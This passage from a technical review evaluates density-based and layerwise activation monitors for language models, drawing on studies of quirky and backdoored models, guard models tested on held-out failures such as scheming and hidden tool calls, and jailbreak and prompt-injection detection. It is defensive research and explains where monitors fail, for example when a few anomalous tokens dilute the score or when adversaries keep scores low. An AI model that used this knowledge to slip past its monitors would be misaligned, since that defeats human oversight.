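The criticism is mathematically correct, and it rules out any guarantee that a density will find unknown failures. Densities can still be useful, since the same scores detect some anomalies very well. An engineer therefore can't validate a monitor on normal data alone. A few realistic examples of failure may not be enough to train a classifier, but they are enough to discover that a score is lower for failures than for normal inputs.

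### Checks to run before relying on a score

1. Fix the direction of the score before looking at any anomalies, and report an AUROC of 0.44 as 0.44. Reporting 0.56 instead, on the grounds that the score could be flipped, measures whether the groups differ and not whether the monitor works.

2. Compute the AUROC of token count alone, then recompute every score with lengths matched, and report how many inputs survived the matching. Do the same for language, format and source wherever the groups differ in them.

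3. Train a small labelled classifier on the same activations. If it succeeds where the density fails, change the score. If both fail, try another layer or another way of combining tokens first.

4. Plot the full distribution of scores for each anomaly type and look at both ends. Anomalies bunched at unusually low scores suggest tight clustering, and the centre and spread terms will show whether that is the cause.

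5. Score some deliberately simple inputs, such as empty messages, one word repeated hundreds of times and activations shrunk towards the reference mean. These are the language-model counterparts of flat colours and grey images.

6. Repeat the ranking at neighbouring layers, with and without unit length, and with a background density subtracted. If the order of the anomaly types changes each time, the result depends on a choice of coordinates that nobody has justified.

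7. Report near anomalies, far anomalies and harmless novelty separately, each with a confidence interval. Saghir's held-out jailbreak result of 0.657 rested on 18 matched texts per group, and its interval ran from 0.488 to 0.853.

8. Keep at least one kind of anomaly out of every design decision and test it once, at the end. It should differ from the kinds used earlier. When Li and colleagues gave a classifier cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other" objects, it learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

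## Tests on language models with hidden or unforeseen bad behaviour

Two groups have nearly run that last check on language models. Johnston and colleagues developed their detectors on one model and tested them on another. Feng and colleagues kept seven kinds of failure out of everything they used to build their monitors. Both groups tested a Mahalanobis distance on activations but drew opposite conclusions: EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, deprioritised the work, while Feng and colleagues recommend making such detectors a standard part of monitoring.

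### Two ways of answering the same question

The quirky models answer questions on subjects such as city populations, school science, the sentiment of a text and arithmetic. A typical prompt is a question about whether a named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The model should answer as well as it can when the character is Alice, and apply a faulty rule when it is Bob. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned Bob's rule. On a few datasets, they began to overfit before learning it.

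EleutherAI earlier reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version of this task, in which a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. The harder version has 16 names of each type. Its reference prompts use four of the Alice-like names, and its test prompts use the last twelve names of each type.

The reference set contains only questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, and the test set only questions from the hardest quarter. On the population questions, the direction of greatest variance in the activations at Mistral's layer 16 separated Alice from Bob, and the next one separated the easy reference questions from the hard test questions. A Mahalanobis distance includes deviations along both directions, so a hard question for Alice can score high because of its difficulty alone.

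### Judging one input or a whole batch

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in online and offline settings. An online detector has access only to the reference set and scores each new input as it arrives, which is necessary for stopping a failure the first time it happens. An offline detector also has access to the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it scores any of them, which suits an operator reviewing past traffic.

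The best offline score was quantum entropy, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from SPECTRE, a method for finding poisoned training data. It starts by whitening the test batch with the reference set's covariance, so that normal data would have variance 1 in every direction. It then finds the principal components of the whitened batch and their variances, v₁, v₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. A variance well above 1 means that the batch spreads out where the reference data don't, as it will if many of its members share something unusual. If cᵢ is an input's coordinate along component i, measured from the reference mean, the score is

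s(h) = w₁c₁² + … + w_d c_d², with wᵢ proportional to exp(α(vᵢ − 1)/(v₁ − 1)).

When α = 0, all the weights are equal and the score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the direction with the most excess variance.

This can avoid dilution. In the earlier example, the full distance detects a shift of five standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions with an AUROC of only about 0.58. If half of a large test batch has that shift, the batch's variance in that direction is 7.25, which makes the direction easy to find. A score that uses only this direction then has an AUROC above 0.999. But if one input in a thousand has the shift, the variance is only 1.025, and sampling noise will hide the direction.

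The quirky test sets favour quantum entropy because Bob examples are common and all follow one rule. EleutherAI makes the related point that if a system can go wrong in more ways than there are anomalies in the batch, each anomaly may be the only one of its type, and the batch is then little help in detecting it.

### Gaussian, flow and dictionary scores on the same task

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors, including a normalizing flow and a sparse autoencoder on Llama. The overall averages hide a sharp difference between the five arithmetic datasets and the five others, so the last two columns of this table average each group separately. All figures are AUROCs.

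| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Flow density | – | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |
| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | – | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| Count of unseen dictionary features | – | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
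| Diagonal distance on dictionary features | – | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.581 |

The overall AUROC of 0.741 across ten datasets is not close to the score on any one of them. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on arithmetic and no better than chance on everything else. On the science questions, which had an extreme shift in labels, its AUROC was 0.365, well below chance.

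The poor results are partly explained by Llama never properly learning to treat Bob differently on the test questions in three of the five non-arithmetic datasets (science, hemispheres and natural language inference), which left little to detect. The results on the other two, population and sentiment, are damaging because Llama did behave differently for Bob on those questions, yet the distance scored only 0.491 and 0.541.

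Detection was easier on Mistral, where quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of nine datasets, 0.975 on sentiment, 0.814 on natural language inference and 0.637 on science. For the plain distance on Mistral, EleutherAI's earlier update gives 0.871 with scores combined across layers, while the later paper gives 0.816. Different handling of layers is a likely cause of the discrepancy, since the distance's performance on a single dataset could vary a lot from one layer to another.

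The flow's poor density score, 0.581, is much stronger evidence against reusing a density from another model and other text than against flows in general. For convenience, EleutherAI reused flows it had already trained on activations from the base version of Llama, rather than fitting one to the easy Alice questions. These flows mapped activations to a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian and has heavier tails. Fine-tuning, or just the unusual prompt format, had apparently moved all the activations, including normal ones, away from the distribution the flow was trained on.

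Fitting a Gaussian to the flow's outputs on the reference set reversed the loss in performance and brought the average to 0.737, but gave no further benefit. The results on each dataset were so close to those for raw activations that EleutherAI called the match somewhat surprising, given how much a flow should rearrange the data. The dictionary also came from the base model, and counting features that never fired on the reference set gave the same average of 0.737.

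### Why the detectors succeed and fail together

Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the unseen-feature count. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most activation-based scores draw the same distinctions. That may be right, but the correlations show only that the detectors tend to perform well on the same datasets, and two detectors with an AUROC of 0.8 could still miss different inputs.

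Scores based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced the output of each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) with its average. On natural language inference with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.568 in EleutherAI's earlier update, and a local outlier factor on attributions had 0.925. Averaging activation and attribution scores gave 0.843 over all datasets, and joining the activations and attributions before computing a distance gave 0.850, both slightly worse than activations alone.

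A simple measurement explains much of the pattern. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations for Alice and Bob at some layer, and Σ the covariance of both groups together. The separation between them is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the centres as a share of the total variance. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception. Llama's centres were closer together than Mistral's.

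These limits are roughly what dilution would produce. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, S = 0.01 would be a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations along one direction, and S = 0.1 would be a shift of about 20. Under ideal Gaussian conditions, the Mahalanobis distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.6 at S = 0.01 and above 0.99 at S = 0.1. Real activations have very unequal variances, so the agreement may be partly luck.

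An operator can't compute S before seeing some of the bad behaviour. EleutherAI tested the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, since measuring it needs no Bob examples, but this variance explained only 21% of the variation in S.

### EleutherAI's decision

EleutherAI tried out detectors on Mistral and held Llama back for validation. Because Llama played no part in the choice of methods, the drop on Llama is more informative than a bad result on another dataset would be. Llama was also the more capable model and had the lower average loss on these tasks.

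Llama changed its answers less sharply for Bob than Mistral did, which accounts for some of the drop. But EleutherAI judged Llama's behaviour still unambiguously quirky and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalies that these methods would not reliably detect. It put the work aside until somebody has a substantially new idea. Johnston and colleagues are a little milder, and think that simple detectors may generally work as weak detectors and may be useful where the stakes are low.

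*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it covers only the easy part of the task and doesn't use activations. Its method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. Losses on inputs that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together, so an input is suspect if its loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted examples. On a quirky addition model, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, the method separated Bob's inputs from Alice's perfectly.

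But the Mahalanobis distance could already do that on addition. Keenan and colleagues also left out the shift from easy to hard questions and used the version of their method that uses the whole test batch. Their backdoor results are more promising for the hard cases. When the trigger depended on the user's occupation, their method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their method takes about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters, while detectors that use activations take about 0.1 seconds. They suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

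Another way to remove normal variation is to compare the suspect model with a second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this to audit models before deployment. Across eight models with planted backdoors, trigger prompts scored on average 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

### Failures held out on purpose

Feng and colleagues addressed a different problem, the difficulty of finding failures that are new to guard models. Companies train these models on nearly every known kind of failure and soon add any new kind to the next training set. MOOD avoids this problem by using a deliberately narrow training set.

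The safety part of the training set has about 85,000 conversations. Feng and colleagues took prompts from an older public dataset, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each result was. The seven held-out failures are:

- jailbreaks, such as a request to sabotage an airliner's navigation written in a simple cipher;
- lying about tools, for example telling the user that a playlist exists after the tool returned an error;
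- hidden tool calls, for example emailing the user's profile to an outsider before answering a question about prime numbers;
- code with security holes;
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and a wish to avoid detection;
- extreme flattery;
- controlling advice, which steers users towards acts that will hurt them.

For the last three, the user's prompts are of the same kind as in training and only the assistant's reply is new. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether the failures had leaked into the training data. It found the defining property in at least 92.8% of the sampled conversations for each failure and in less than 8% of those from the training data, though many of the matches in the training data were the model's mistakes. The failure conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so length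 is unlikely to explain the results. Matching lengths and recomputing the scores would be a stronger check.

### Adding a distance to a guard model

The main experiments never ask a density to do the job alone. Feng and colleagues add its score to the guard model's:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

The two scores have very different scales, so the choice of λ, which controls the density's influence, matters a lot. λ is set to the largest value that doesn't lower recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. This choice uses no examples of the new failures. The threshold is then set to allow false alarms on 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data.

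They also tested perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Here the model had trained on safe conversations, so perplexity is in effect a density over text instead of activations. These are the recalls with monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe kind | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
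| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

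The distance improved recall on every row. The gain is large for jailbreaks and over ten percentage points for scheming. But on insecure code and lying about tools, the guard model caught less than the 1% that flagging conversations at random would catch at this false positive rate, and the best combination caught barely more.

Perplexity helps when the whole reply is unusual, as with flattery, which fills a reply with words that a model trained on ordinary conversations gives low probability. In one of the tool conversations, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are surprising, so they barely change the average over the conversation. Adding perplexity to the distance therefore lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%, although the overall average rose slightly.

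To see where the distance helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5 32B, along their main directions of variance. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice lay near the same line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own output. Tool failures and insecure code lay farther from the line, and their detection improved most in relative terms, though from almost zero.

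The benefit also seems to depend on the threshold. In a supplementary comparison at a 0.5% false positive rate, the guard model alone caught 33.7%, and combining it with the distance, perplexity or both raised that to between 34.9% and 36.0%. A gain of one or two points would be much less impressive, though the exact sizes are doubtful because some of that comparison's figures at 1% don't match the main results.

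### Bigger models and broader training data

Average recall over the eight test sets rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in Gemma 2:

| Base model | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
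| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen monitor with both detectors slightly beat a guard model more than 20 times its size. The Qwen monitor caught more of the scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but less of the controlling advice (74.2% against 86.3%). Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma did worse with the detectors because they used the same training settings for every model size.

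Combining five guard models and using the output that signalled the most risk didn't help. The combination had an average recall of 37.1%, because the models' outputs were too similar.

A real guard model may train on far more kinds of failure than this one did, and that variety might help it recognise new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained on six of the held-out failures and tested on the seventh. Recall could also rise simply because two failures resemble each other, so they compared the result with the share of conversations caught by at least one of six guard models, each trained with only one of the extra failures. For Gemma 2 9B, training on all six together gave higher recall than this baseline on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), but lower recall on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%). Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.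 Training on more kinds of failure therefore helps with some new failures, but an operator can't know in advance which ones.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate holds only for safe conversations like those in training. On 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised the false positive rate from 0% to 98.4%.

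At the same threshold, the same monitor had a recall of only 1.8% on insecure code, so it was about 50 times more likely to flag a harmless chat in Swahili. Yet code is also clearly different from the training conversations. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning had taught the guard model to ignore differences that didn't matter for its safe-or-unsafe decision, but happened to preserve the difference in language.

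Perplexity was much less sensitive to the translation. Combined with the guard model, it flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and had an average recall of 43.1%, 1.7 points below that of the distance. An operator with multilingual traffic might well prefer perplexity despite its slightly lower recall.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.6%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. The fix takes little effort, but 7.6% is still over seven times the intended rate, and 20 unnoticed examples of a real failure in the reference data could make the monitor accept that failure too.

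MOOD has no similar test with harmless code, tool errors or role-play. Some of the gain on jailbreaks may therefore come from their odd format, in which case the monitor would also flag harmless puzzles written in cipher.

### Discouraging and encouraging results

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the studies applied different standards. EleutherAI wanted AUROCs uniformly very close to 1, so that a detector could be trusted on a new task. Its average of 0.741, from a mix of perfect and chance-level scores, fails that standard. Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether adding a score that takes little compute improves on a guard model alone. It did, raising detection of unforeseen failures from 31.3% to 38.1%, though the monitor still misses more than three in five of them.

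The tasks give a monitor different evidence. Detectors for the quirky models have to pick up a difference in processing, often when the answer is the same. In MOOD, the failure is visible in the conversation and the activations come from a separate guard model, so good results there are not evidence that density modelling could catch a language model that gives an ordinary answer for a bad reason.

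How each study treated normal data probably matters most. Johnston and colleagues built a shift into their normal test inputs by making them harder than the reference questions and using new names. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on safe conversations that closely resemble the reference set and tested the shift separately, where the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 98.4%. If they had mixed the Swahili conversations into their normal data before setting the threshold, the distance would have looked far worse. Deployment traffic changes constantly, so the quirky test is closer in this respect to what a monitor will face, even though its anomalies are more artificial.

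### A wider comparison from September 2026

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared density scores on six language models. They fitted the detectors only to safe data and treated three categories of unsafe behaviour as anomalies. They started from the premise that each input activates few dictionary features and that similar inputs activate mostly the same ones. A detector that compares an input only with similar safe inputs, on a small set of features, therefore works in far fewer dimensions.

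Their simpler method sorts the safe inputs into clusters by their feature strengths. It keeps only the features that fire most often on safe data, finds the nearest cluster centre, and adds up the absolute differences from that centre over the features it has kept. This is nearly the reverse of EleutherAI's count of unseen features, since a feature that never fired on safe data can't raise the score at all. The more elaborate method learns, for each cluster, which features to keep and a small adjustment to the autoencoder, and scores the reconstruction error. These are the AUROCs:

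| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Frequent features | Reconstruction by cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |

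One of the two dictionary methods was the best unsupervised detector on four of the six models and within 0.025 of the best on the others. The gain over a plain Mahalanobis distance was mostly small, though it was substantial on GPT-oss and 0.045 on Gemma 4. Rankings by recall at a 5% false positive rate were even less consistent. These results fit EleutherAI's finding that changing the representation usually makes little difference, but the gain on GPT-oss is a reason to try it anyway.

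Most of these AUROCs are far higher than any obtained with Llama on the non-arithmetic quirky questions, presumably because unsafe requests differ from safe ones in subject and wording as well as in how the model processes them. The supervised probe did best by a clear margin on every model, but unlike the other detectors, it was trained on labelled unsafe examples.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that unsafe inputs tended to land in a small subset of the safe clusters, which a single threshold for all clusters does not account for. When they used a labelled sample of about 1% of the data to rescale the scores for each cluster, the dictionary methods came close to the best possible performance.

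## Detecting jailbreaks, backdoors and injected instructions

Attackers cause some of the failures that operators most want to catch. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model processes, such as an email, to get the model to follow it instead of the user.

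A density fitted to normal activations is attractive because operators rarely know a backdoor's trigger, or the wording of a jailbreak or injected instruction, in advance. But attacks often use unusual text, so a detector can score well on them just by recognising that the text is unusual.

### Distance from helpful requests

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried an early version on chat assistants. They fitted a Gaussian to activations from prompts that asked for ordinary help, then scored unseen prompts from both that set and a set of harmful requests. The helpful prompts had no classes, which the usual relative Mahalanobis distance needs, so they replaced the background Gaussian with one that ignores correlations:

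s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ_diag keeps only the variances. The score is high when coordinates that are individually ordinary occur in an unusual combination. For the earlier pair of coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, the point (1, −1) scores 198 and (1, 1) scores about −1. The weakness is that (10, 10), which is ten standard deviations out in both coordinates, scores about −100 and so looks more normal than either.

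Without any harmful examples, the detector's best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. A detector on a model with 13 million parameters, also given ten, reached 0.86, about the same as the larger model without them. Bai and colleagues accepted weaker detection of harmful requests from the purely unsupervised score because it could also reject other requests unlike the helpful ones.

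### Comparing each layer with the next

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a complete monitor of this kind, called LCF. It runs once per prompt, at the last prompt token, before the model generates any output.

1. Record the vector at every layer and subtract each from the next: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. In a residual stream, this difference is what one layer added.
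2. Over 200 clean examples, compute the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of every coordinate of δ_ℓ. The layer's score is the diagonal distance s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.
3. Subtract each layer's average clean score from s_ℓ and divide by the standard deviation of its clean scores. This puts all layers on the same scale.
4. Treat these standardised scores as one short vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance D from the clean average, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for the covariance.
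5. Rescore each clean example with step 4 refitted to the other 199, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the results. Any prompt above it gets a fixed safe reply.

For Llama 3 8B, this reduces 131,072 numbers to 32 layer scores and then to one number. Two hundred examples are enough for a usable shrinkage estimate of the correlations among the layer scores. Step 4 also treats unusually small layer scores as suspicious, so LCF could in principle catch anomalies that are too close to the reference mean, like the hateful tweets in Saghir's experiments.

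The threshold should flag 10% of clean inputs, but in the backdoor tests it flagged 12.5% to 15.7% on average, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to sampling variation with only 200 examples. A bias probably contributes too, since the rate was below 10% in only 2 of the 56 backdoor tests. Step 5 refits only the last stage, so each clean example still affects the means and standard deviations used in step 2. For Gaussian data, this makes the squared distance of a new clean input about 2% larger on average than that of a calibration example.

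### Backdoors and the two excluded cases

Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to respond with negative sentiment or refuse to answer when a trigger appeared. They used seven kinds of attack for each of these two behaviours, which gave 14 backdoors per model. The triggers included an odd word, a fixed opening phrase and a particular sentence structure. Without a defence, the triggers worked 98% to 100% of the time on average. The table shows how often they still worked with LCF running.

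| Model | Attack success, reported average | Attack success, all 14 backdoors | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The first two columns differ because Min and colleagues left one backdoor out of the average for Llama and one for the larger Qwen. Both were negative-sentiment backdoors with a randomly selected trigger, and they worked about 77% of the time. The researchers excluded them because the models also produced the bad behaviour on clean inputs, so the backdoors weren't really hidden. Even the best single layer separated triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.67.

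The reported averages exclude models that misbehave without a trigger, so they leave out a way LCF can fail. LCF is meant for operators who don't know whether their model is compromised, and they calibrate it on that model's own activations. If the bad behaviour has leaked into the clean examples, the monitor learns it as normal. The exclusion has some justification, because ordinary testing should reveal such a model.

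They also hide uneven results among the remaining backdoors. On Llama, a refusal backdoor with combined triggers got past LCF 30% of the time, and one triggered by a single odd word did so 12% of the time.

An operator who has a trusted clean copy of the model can instead compare the two models' predictions. CleanGen, a defence that works this way, reduced attack success on Llama to 1.3% and left 2.2% of clean outputs incoherent. On Gemma it did worse than LCF, letting 12.3% of attacks succeed.

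### Harmful requests in plain wording

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues applied LCF to the original models, without backdoors. "DAN" prompts tell the model to play an AI with no rules, and GCG prompts end in a string of optimised gibberish. As a control, the researchers also tested 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording at all. These are the shares that LCF flagged:

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
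|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful, plain wording | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama, LCF was only about twice as likely to flag a plainly worded harmful request as a clean one, and the AUROC was 0.647. Most of its success with jailbreaks on that model must therefore come from how the jailbreaks are worded. Min and colleagues suggest that the figure is much higher for the larger Qwen because bigger models represent harmful content more distinctly. That may be right, but the clean inputs came from an instruction-tuning set, so they also differed from the harmful requests in subject and style. A better comparison would use harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones.

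The models do contain the information that LCF misses. Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector. LLMScan measures how skipping a layer or replacing a token affects a model, then trains a small classifier on labelled examples of one attack. On plainly worded harmful requests, its AUROC was at least 0.981 for every model. Averaged over the four types of prompt, its AUROC was 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama but only 0.03 higher on the larger Qwen.

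LLMScan had an advantage because it was trained on the same type of prompt it was tested on. A fairer test on the Llama backdoors trained several classifiers on LCF's standardised layer scores, leaving one attack out of training each time. The best classifier missed 5.6% of attacks, while LCF missed 9.4%. Labels from known attacks therefore helped even against an attack the classifier had not seen.

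### Injected instructions

The prompt-injection tests show more directly that LCF can respond to unusual inputs and miss harmful ones. Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 coding questions from the BIPIA benchmark and made two altered versions of each, one with a harmless diversion, such as an instruction to reply in cipher, and one with malicious code. They calibrated LCF separately for emails and coding questions because calibration on a general set of clean instructions did not transfer to either.

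LCF flagged every harmless diversion on all four models, and all the malicious code in emails, where code looks out of place. In coding questions, it flagged 43% of the malicious code on Llama, 88% on the smaller Qwen, 91% on Gemma and 100% on the larger Qwen. One coding question on Llama scored 4.24 when clean and 16.47 with an instruction to use a Caesar cipher. With code that would let an outsider run commands on the machine, it scored 3.65, below both the clean version and the threshold of 5.57.

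The benchmark's format may partly explain even the perfect scores. In the published examples, a bracketed label introduces an instruction to the assistant, which is a strong clue that a real attacker could leave out. Min and colleagues argue that length can't explain the results, because longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones. But that compares injections only with each other. Testing whether any added text raises the score would require adding ordinary sentences that contain no instruction.

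### Signals at different depths

Min and colleagues divided each network into thirds and measured how well individual layers separated triggered inputs from clean ones. These are average AUROCs over the 14 backdoors:

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
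| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 |

The best single layer for detection was in the last third for 11 of Gemma's 14 backdoors, but in the middle third for half of Llama's. DAN and GCG prompts caused their largest deviations in the first six layers, and softer role-play did so somewhat later. Harmful requests in plain wording caused theirs between layers 12 and 23. This order makes sense if early layers respond to strange wording and later ones to meaning.

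Min and colleagues associate prompt injections with the middle layers, but their results are mixed. In four of the eight combinations of model and setting in which they tested harmless diversions, at least two of the three strongest layers were in the last third of the network. The pattern is better read as a tendency than as a way to identify the type of attack.

There is still good reason to monitor more than one layer. On the smaller Qwen, 14.2% of backdoor attacks succeeded against a monitor that used only the third-from-last layer, compared with 0.9% against LCF, which combines layers. But combining layers can also weaken detection, because uninformative layers can dilute a strong signal. The Llama backdoor that succeeded 30% of the time against LCF did so only 0.5% of the time against the single-layer monitor.

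### Fitting a second Gaussian to harmful examples

LCF's reference data are all harmless. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, fit one Gaussian to activations from 8,000 benign instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones. At each token the model generates, and at each of eight selected layers, the score is the difference between the two squared Mahalanobis distances:

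r(h) = D²_benign(h) − D²_malicious(h).

Up to a constant, this is twice the log of the ratio of malicious to benign density. TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens and over the layers, then smooths the result again. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a judge, by default the monitored model itself, decides whether the text so far is unsafe. If the judge finds it safe, the score resets and the reply continues.

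At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign requests, so Liu and colleagues follow the score during generation. The activations drifted towards the malicious group as the model wrote its answer, almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B. TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after 86 on average for one attack.

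This is consistent with LCF's success on prompts alone. LCF can flag a prompt full of gibberish because it is far from normal prompts, even if it doesn't resemble an openly malicious one. TrajGuard flags it only once that resemblance appears.

Across four models and 12 types of jailbreak, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to 5%. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that checked only the prompt, reduced it to 8%. Attacks written in cipher were harder to stop, and their success rate fell only from 29% to 14%.

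Most of TrajGuard's precision comes from the judge. Without it, the false positive rate on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. More than half of these requests were chosen because they sound dangerous. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no density score, also added 1.0 point. The two Gaussians were mainly useful for determining when to call the judge, which cut the added delay by about three quarters.

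### What harmful examples add and remove

A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Suppose benign activations have mean 0, malicious ones have mean 4, and both have variance 1. The last column gives the squared distance to the nearer mean.

| Activation | Benign-only score | Difference score | Distance to nearer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, typical benign | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| 4, typical malicious | 16 | 16 | 0 |
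| −10, unlike either | 100 | −96 | 100 |

The benign-only score flags both the malicious activation and the unfamiliar one, whether or not the unfamiliar one is harmful. The difference score flags only the malicious activation and gives the unfamiliar one the safest score of all. It therefore avoids a false alarm on harmless Swahili text but can miss a new kind of attack.

TrajGuard gives each Gaussian its own covariance, which makes its scores on unfamiliar inputs less predictable. If the two means coincide in some direction but the malicious group's standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, an activation 20 units from the means in that direction gets a difference score of +69. The monitor would call it malicious only because the malicious examples varied slightly more in that direction.

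*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) fits Gaussians with a shared covariance to safe and unsafe inputs, and flags anything far from both as new. An operator could then block inputs close to known harm and send unfamiliar ones to a reviewer. None of these designs is secure by itself, since an adversary who knows how a monitor computes its score may be able to keep that score low.

Detectors that use labelled examples still need to be calibrated for each deployment. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) scores a prompt by the share of malicious examples among its nearest neighbours, averaged over a range of layers. With all settings, including the threshold, carried over from other models to Gemma 4 E2B, its F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Resetting only the threshold raised F1 to 0.79 on text and 0.98 on images.

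## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

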